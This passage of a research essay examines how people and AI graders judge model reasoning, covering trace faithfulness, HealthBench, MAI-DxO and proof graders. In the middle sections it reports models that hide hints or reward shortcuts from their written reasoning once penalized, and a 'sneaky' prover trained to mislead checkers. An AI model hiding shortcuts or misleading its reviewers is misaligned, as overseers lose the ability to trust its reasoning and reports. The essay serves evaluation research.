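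The critics also did not rerun the set-up behind the increase from 42.9% to 58.5%, though its reward model had the same blind spot. The programming result is more credible. The software cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. However, the result comes from only ten students and was barely statistically significant.

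The critics also don't dispute that rewarding approval can encourage a model to mislead. They say it has already happened in commercial systems that developers optimized on feedback from users rather than paid evaluators. They object that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF. That seems right for the reading task, and its figures shouldn't be used as estimates for current models.

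### Traces that help the model and tire the reader

Developers also train smaller models directly on written reasoning, by having them imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the traces that people find clear are the ones that improve the smaller model's performance.

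The researchers used questions about which events in a person's life happened at the same time. Each question came with a short list of facts that contained the answer. They trained four small models, from one to eight billion parameters, on about 3,800 of these questions, paired with one of four kinds of reasoning, and tested them on 950 others. Separately, they asked 100 people, 25 for each kind of reasoning, to read five examples and rate the reasoning on several five-point scales.

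| Reasoning in the training examples | Readers' scores out of 5 | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1's own traces, where its answer was right | 3.40 on average | Best for three of the four models |
| Summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini | 4.24–4.55 | Usually in between |
| Explanations by GPT-4o-mini, based on the traces | 4.26–4.29 | Usually in between |
| Correct traces assembled by a program from the relevant facts | 4.56–4.86 | Among the worst |

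R1's traces scored lowest on every quality, and the program's traces scored highest on most or all of them. Readers also found R1's traces far more mentally demanding, with a median rating of 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.31 for the program's. (The paper calls all of these figures medians, although values such as 4.65 look more like averages.) A developer who chose training data by these ratings would have discarded the traces that worked best and kept those that helped least.

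The readers reasonably gave the program's traces high marks for clarity, since the traces were correct and easy to follow. But a trace's clarity to people poorly predicted how well a model could learn from it. Correctness didn't predict this either, since the program's correct traces and the deliberately incorrect ones both did worse as training data than anything derived from R1. The most likely explanation is that R1's long traces contain a lot of intermediate work that a summary of under 100 words leaves out, though the experiment didn't vary length separately.

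These readers were members of the public recruited through the website Prolific, not domain experts. Most had a degree, and 10% to 15% had a doctorate or equivalent, but the questions were simple enough that their education hardly mattered. Bhambri and colleagues suggest repeating the study with experts on mathematics or programming problems. An expert might learn more from a long, messy trace than a lay reader does, for instance by noticing that an abandoned attempt ruled something out.

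One question was whether the reasoning helped readers understand why the model reached its conclusion. The program's traces got their highest score on this question, 4.86. But the program had assembled them by looking up facts in the passage, so they did not record any language model's reasoning. The readers mistook a clear argument for an account of how the model reached its answer.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

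Researchers need a different test to tell whether a trace is faithful to what produced the answer. In one such test, summarized in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the options. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful trace would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

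Chen and colleagues then trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings their traces mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Often the trace contained an argument for the wrong answer instead. These models are now old, but the test still helps show why a trace can be both persuasive and unfaithful.

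In that experiment, nobody rewarded or punished the models for what they wrote in their traces. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty meant for a model's solutions to its written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without properly doing the task.

*Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's full safety report (2026, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*), found that shortcut-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, so anyone monitoring the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

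At the start, the model mentioned about 89 of every 100 shortcuts it took and didn't mention the other 11. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, those 100 would have become 126 by the end, of which the model mentioned 80 and didn't mention 46. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the number a reader could find in the traces fell by about a tenth. The drop in terminology is much larger, perhaps because the model had previously discussed many shortcuts that it didn't take.

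This was one small run and wasn't part of any released model's training. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the obvious explanation. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Expert ratings could have the same effect if developers trained models on them. A physician might mark down a trace that includes "the question seems to expect pneumonia, so I'll go with that". The low mark would be fair, because this is a bad way to make a diagnosis. But the model could avoid another low mark either by examining the evidence or by leaving the sentence out, and leaving it out is easier. After enough training, the traces might read like careful clinical reasoning while the model still picked whatever diagnosis the question's wording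 seemed to suggest. None of the experiments here tested for this by training a model on experts' ratings of its traces.

### Training with a checker

Other work suggests that training can make reasoning easier to check without making wrong answers more convincing. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a large model write solutions to grade-school math problems and a much smaller model check them. The large model was rewarded for solutions that the checker accepted, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrained the checker to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including the latest ones from the sneaky role.

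As this training progressed, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although the model was not trained on human judgments. They judged the sneaky solutions less accurately, so the training also made the model better at misleading people.

This differs from RLHF mainly because a model in the helpful role received no reward for a wrong solution, however convincing. In the earlier formula, approval of wrong answers adds *w*(1 − *a*) to the reward. Requiring a right answer removes that term, so clear writing raises the reward only when the answer is right. Rewarding right steps in competition mathematics works similarly, provided the labelers can recognize a sound step.

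Models that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for right answers solved more problems than those also trained for legibility, but people found their solutions harder to evaluate. Readers in the study by Bhambri and colleagues found R1's traces the hardest to follow, and R1 was also trained largely on whether its final answers were right. Developers could avoid this trade-off by letting a model reason however works best and having it write a separate rationale for the reader, though the rationale may not reflect the model's reasoning.

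A bigger obstacle outside mathematics is that the method needs a known correct answer for every training problem. A developer could use it for diagnoses that a biopsy later confirmed, or for questions about what rule a cited case states. Where the law is unsettled, the developer would have to rely on what lawyers find convincing.

Even without an answer key, developers can stop an explanation from suggesting more certainty than the model has. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated this likelihood when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, but the answers were no more accurate, and people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This fits the contracts professors'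 preference for longer answers, although the participants in this study mostly couldn't have answered the questions themselves.

Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, plainly admitting doubt when confidence was low. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the style of an explanation can give readers information if something other than their approval determines it. The approach depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its errors. The study of the Spanish medical exam suggests that it may not help with faulty reasoning behind a right answer.

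## Rating designs that keep style and correctness apart

Researchers in medicine and mathematics have found some ways to limit the influence of style. Savage and colleagues had physicians search rationales for errors without knowing which answers were wrong, and the ProofRank team compared style only among correct proofs. Style has no effect on proof checkers such as Lean. Other designs can help where a formal proof is impossible or would take too much work, although each has drawbacks.

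### Criteria written for the question

Experts can write down what a good answer must contain and then apply the same criteria to every answer. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) does this for 5,000 health conversations, using 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries were involved. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a rater only decides whether the answer meets it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

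In an invented example, a user describes sudden chest pain. The criteria award 10 points for advising the user to call an ambulance and 4 for asking about other symptoms, and deduct 8 for suggesting rest. A blunt two-line answer could earn all 14 points, and an answer that suggests rest would lose 8 however elegant it is.

Judging answers against particular criteria leaves less room for a general impression, but it doesn't make physicians agree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 such judgments. The physicians, usually two per case, split on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of judgments were "met", two raters who judged at random at that rate would split 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Kappa is therefore about 0.36, close to the estimate for mathematicians judging whether a proof shows insight.

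Vague criteria may be one reason raters disagree. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research showing that such criteria can lead raters to rely on overall impressions. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more on criteria that called for a value judgment, but the wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Differences in how strict the physicians were also mattered little. Missing information had a larger effect. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous as when nothing was uncertain, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

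Asking smaller questions may help separate correctness from style. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad scoring principles with a tree of yes-or-no items, and the kappa between its automated evaluation and six experts rose from 0.43 to 0.79. This large gain is in agreement between the software and the experts, not among the experts themselves.

Fixed criteria can also reward long lists, as the rubric for o1-preview's management cases did. Deducting points reduces this problem. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes two company benchmarks, on pathology reports and clinical-trial documents, in which penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models. Benchmarks can also adjust scores for length, which LLM Reference says is standard for HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench. But this can penalize an answer that needs the extra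 words.

Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who created HealthBench Professional, compared models with physicians who had unlimited time, web access and tasks matched to their specialty. A version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians still scored higher. These conditions were much fairer to the physicians than those in the R-IDEA comparisons, and lack of time can't explain the result. But the result depends on the criteria being the right ones. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians reviewed each example, which guards against one person's eccentric view but not against a view that most physicians share.

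A related objection in *GAPS* (2025) is that the original HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting one criterion above another. *GAPS* proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines instead. That would make the weights easier to defend, though a guideline can't anticipate everything a particular patient needs.

### Simulated consultations with a known diagnosis

A test can keep prose from influencing the score by scoring only the diagnosis. Microsoft has done this on a large scale with the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors. One of the five challenges the leading diagnosis, and another objects to wasteful tests. Microsoft published its latest results in Science in October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

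In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version of the test. They turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. A doctor or AI system started with two or three sentences about the patient and had to ask for everything else. A language model with the full case file answered questions and supplied test results. If someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the model invented a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of these responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic.

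Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. It counted a diagnosis as correct if adding any missing detail would not change the patient's treatment much, so a terse answer could pass. Physicians independently graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model's grade on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the journal cases in the 2026 results. Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references, and on 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

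In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected, among other things, that the physicians in the 2025 version couldn't look anything up. The new results largely answer this objection, since access to references closed only 14 points of the 61-point gap. The physicians still worked alone, when in practice they would refer many of these patients to specialists. But MAI-DxO's lead is far too large for writing style to explain, especially as nobody scored its writing.

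The same feature limits what the test shows about reasoning, because a system can reach the right diagnosis from a misread scan or a false belief about the disease and still get full credit. GPT-4 sometimes reached the right diagnosis this way on the journal's image quiz.

The benchmark also records the estimated cost of the medical tests ordered, which measures part of the process without requiring anyone to judge prose. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model used alone was right 78.6% of the time at an average cost of $7,850 per case. One configuration of MAI-DxO, also built on o3, was right 79.9% of the time at about $2,400. The two would score about the same if graded only on outcomes, although o3 alone ordered tests costing more than three times as much.

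The 2025 version also contained no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often a system diagnoses a disease that isn't there. Suppose one in 100 patients at a clinic has a rare disease, and a system detects 83% of these cases but also diagnoses a rare disease in 5% of the other patients. Out of 10,000 patients, it would make 83 correct rare-disease diagnoses and 495 false ones, so only about 14% would be correct.

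A correct diagnosis does not guarantee good care. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), David Reich of Mount Sinai, commenting on another study of AI diagnosis, said that outcomes in real medicine are "much more subtle and perhaps more diverse". Microsoft plans a study of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, in which researchers will compare MAI-DxO's assessments with those of physicians.

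### The same reasoning in two styles

To measure how much style affects a rater, researchers can hold the reasoning fixed and change the prose. The disease-test puzzle had a polished wrong rationale and a rough right one. Here are the two missing combinations:

> Of 1,000 people tested, one has the disease and tests positive. At 95% specificity, about 50 of the other 999 also test positive, so the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 2%.

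> Test never misses a real case. Only 5% of healthy people come up positive. So a positive is wrong 5% of the time, 95% they have it.

If raters see all four kinds of text, their scores can separate the effect of the error from the effect of the writing. Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs, but used them to test an AI checker. Yang and colleagues had attorneys compare legal work after reversing which version was longer, but did not plant a known error.

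A full version with experts could work as follows:

1. Specialists select rationales that they have checked and found sound, and plant one serious error in a copy of each.
2. An editor or an AI model writes each version in both plain and polished prose, and another specialist confirms that the content hasn't changed.
3. Each rater sees only one of the four versions of any rationale, decides whether it passes, and identifies the first fault if it doesn't.

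Suppose the raters pass these shares of the texts (the numbers are invented):

| | Plain prose | Polished prose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound reasoning | 80% | 92% |
| One planted error | 20% | 45% |

Polished prose raises the false positive rate from 20% to 45% and lowers the false negative rate from 20% to 8%, so the raters are responding to style. They are also responding to correctness, since an error lowers the pass rate by 60 percentage points in plain prose and 47 in polished prose. If the ratings measured only resemblance to expert writing, an error would not change the pass rate in either style.

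The table also helps to show whether polish hides errors or merely makes raters more lenient. A standard measure of how well people tell two things apart is

d′ = z(pass rate for sound reasoning) − z(pass rate for flawed reasoning)

where z converts a percentage to its position on a normal curve. Here d′ is 1.68 for plain prose and 1.53 for polished prose. The raters can tell sound from flawed reasoning nearly as well in both styles, but they apply a lower standard to polished text. Asking them to be stricter with it might therefore fix much of the problem. If d′ had fallen to 0.5, stricter marking would mostly have replaced false positives with false negatives, and the raters would have needed more time or better access to sources.

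About 50 judgments of flawed texts in each style would usually be enough to detect an effect of this size (20% versus 45%), but distinguishing 20% from 30% would take about 290. Both figures assume independent judgments, so a study with only a few raters would need more.

Preparing the texts takes the most work, since every rationale needs four versions and a specialist to check them. A planted error may also be easier to find than a real one, because a changed drug dose appears on the page, while a decisive test that the model never ordered does not. Researchers could instead use errors that models have actually made, provided someone has identified where they are. They should also mix the texts with raters' ordinary work if possible, because raters who expect planted errors will search harder than usual.

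### Graders that copy the experts

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers have an AI model do the grading. This works well for narrow comparisons. Luong and colleagues found that a program built on Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 decisions about whether a final answer was right. But they treated their proof grader as only a reasonable proxy for human grading, and had people grade the proofs for their main results.

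*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely seven AI graders matched 48 experts on university-level proofs. Five models attempted 272 problems, and the experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Where possible, two experts graded each problem's proofs and a third settled disagreements. The experts were told to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference solution. They passed 67.7% of the proofs.

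| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs failed | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 26% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the others, treating the experts' verdicts as correct. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its two kinds of error partly canceled out. Out of 100 proofs, it would pass about 13 that the experts failed and fail about 8 that they passed. So a similar average score is weak evidence that a grader agrees with experts.

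These graders, which are no longer the strongest available, tended to be too lenient in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis some were too harsh, apparently because they marked proofs down for not spelling out standard steps that experts accepted. Gonzalez and colleagues found that formatting explained a small part of the errors by Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, which correlated weakly (about 0.16 and 0.17) with how densely a proof used LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. They found no such correlation for GPT-5.2 Pro.

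Mahinpei, Druchyna and Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, found that an AI grader was mostly too strict. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, each graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem in a computer science course. The two teaching assistants gave the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time, but the model agreed with the graduate assistant only 67% of the time and with the undergraduate 63%. On the last part, the teaching assistants agreed on 93% of the answers, while the model agreed with each of them on 33%.

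The model often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for not using the instructor's approach. Penalizing a different approach is the false negative that arises when a grader checks for resemblance to a reference solution. The study had no separate ground truth, so the model may sometimes have been right to be strict, but students shouldn't lose marks for following the course's conventions.

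One response to such mismatches is to fit the grader to expert ratings. This can improve agreement, but the grader will also learn whatever biases the experts have. Suppose that experts' ratings depend on soundness (*S*) and polish (*P*), both measured in standard deviations, like this:

rating = *S* + 0.3*P* + random error

A grader trained to predict these ratings will learn to give polish a weight of 0.3, because that makes its predictions more accurate. Collecting more ratings averages out the random error but doesn't change the weight on polish.

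The problem gets worse if the grader can't judge soundness. Sound answers are often polished, so polish helps to predict soundness. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, the best prediction of the experts' ratings from polish alone gives polish a weight of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, almost three times the 0.3 that the experts gave it.

Testing the grader on new ratings from the same experts wouldn't reveal this bias, because a grader that correctly ignored polish would agree with the experts less. *EvidenceAgentBench* reports that on MedHELM, a collection of 121 medical tasks, a jury of AI models agreed with clinicians (ICC 0.47) slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other (0.43). This could mean that the jury can stand in for another clinician, or that the jury and the clinicians both prefer polished answers. Texts with planted errors provide a better test, because researchers know which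 ones a grader should fail.

### Saving experts' time without losing good proofs

AI graders may be more useful for deciding what experts should read. Mahinpei and colleagues similarly suggest using models to point out possible problems and leaving the grades to people. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* develops this idea for research problems, where valid solutions are rare and throwing one away is a serious loss. The method limits the share of valid solutions that a filter may reject, for example to 5%, and aims to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

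If a share *p* of the solutions are valid, and the filter rejects a share *f* of the valid ones and *r* of the invalid ones, then the number that experts must read for each valid solution they find is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

The OSVerify method separates finding possible errors from confirming them. One model examines the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and lists anything that might be wrong. It can see the full proof throughout, so it doesn't flag a fact as unproven when an earlier part established it. A second model checks each alleged error several times, usually 16, and classifies it as unreal, minor or serious. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one alleged error receives, and the filter rejects the proof if this score is too high.

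Checking a specific allegation was much easier than judging a whole proof. On research problems from First Proof, the same model scored 0.68 at ranking bad cases above good ones when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it checked specific allegations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The table below applies the formula to these problems, assuming one solution in 20 is valid. Each filter may reject up to 5% of valid solutions.

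| Filter | Invalid solutions rejected | Solutions read per valid one found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 20 |
| 16 AI verdicts on the whole proof | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with extra training for the second model | 62.3% | 8.5 |

The researchers chose each filter's cut-off using the same solutions on which they measured its performance, so the filters would probably do somewhat worse on new problems. They also used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, so stronger models might do better.

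One of their three tests also mixes up correctness and style. For problems from the Putnam undergraduate contest, the valid solutions were official ones and the invalid solutions came from AI models, so a filter could do well by recognizing how official solutions are written. Extra training helped most on this test, raising the share of invalid solutions rejected from 70% to 90%. It didn't help on a test where AI models wrote both the valid and the invalid solutions. The researchers say this is because the first model had already missed the remaining errors there. They may be right, but the Putnam result is still the least convincing of the three. Without the extra training, OSVerify beat the 16 verdicts on all three tests.

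Even if the filter keeps to the limit of rejecting 5% of valid solutions on average, most of the valid solutions it rejects could be proofs that look strange, such as the first version of the Unique Games proof. The researchers wouldn't notice this if they set the cut-off using conventional solutions. Experts could catch it by reading a random sample of the rejected solutions, though that would use up some of the time the filter saves.

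The researchers also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central mathematical problem. It found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, but all the main conclusions held after revision. A filter that rejected every paper with a real mistake would have discarded 11 correct results, so someone still has to decide which mistakes a competent author could repair.

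### Checklist for a published reasoning rating

- **What did the raters read?** Check whether they had the patient's record or the cited cases.
- **What did the question ask?** The best sign is a specific task, such as finding the first false step, with separate scores for correctness and writing.
- **Did anything independent establish the right answer?** If so, check whether the raters knew it when they scored the reasoning.
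- **How often did raters accept wrong answers and reject right ones?** Read both rates alongside the model's accuracy.
- **On how many bad answers did the raters agree?** An overall agreement figure doesn't show this.
- **Were the texts similar in length and format?** If not, look for a comparison in which the researchers changed the style and kept the content.
- **Can an answer lose points for saying too much?** Look for deductions or an adjustment for length.
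- **If an AI model did the grading, how did the researchers test it?** A test on known errors is worth more than agreement with experts.
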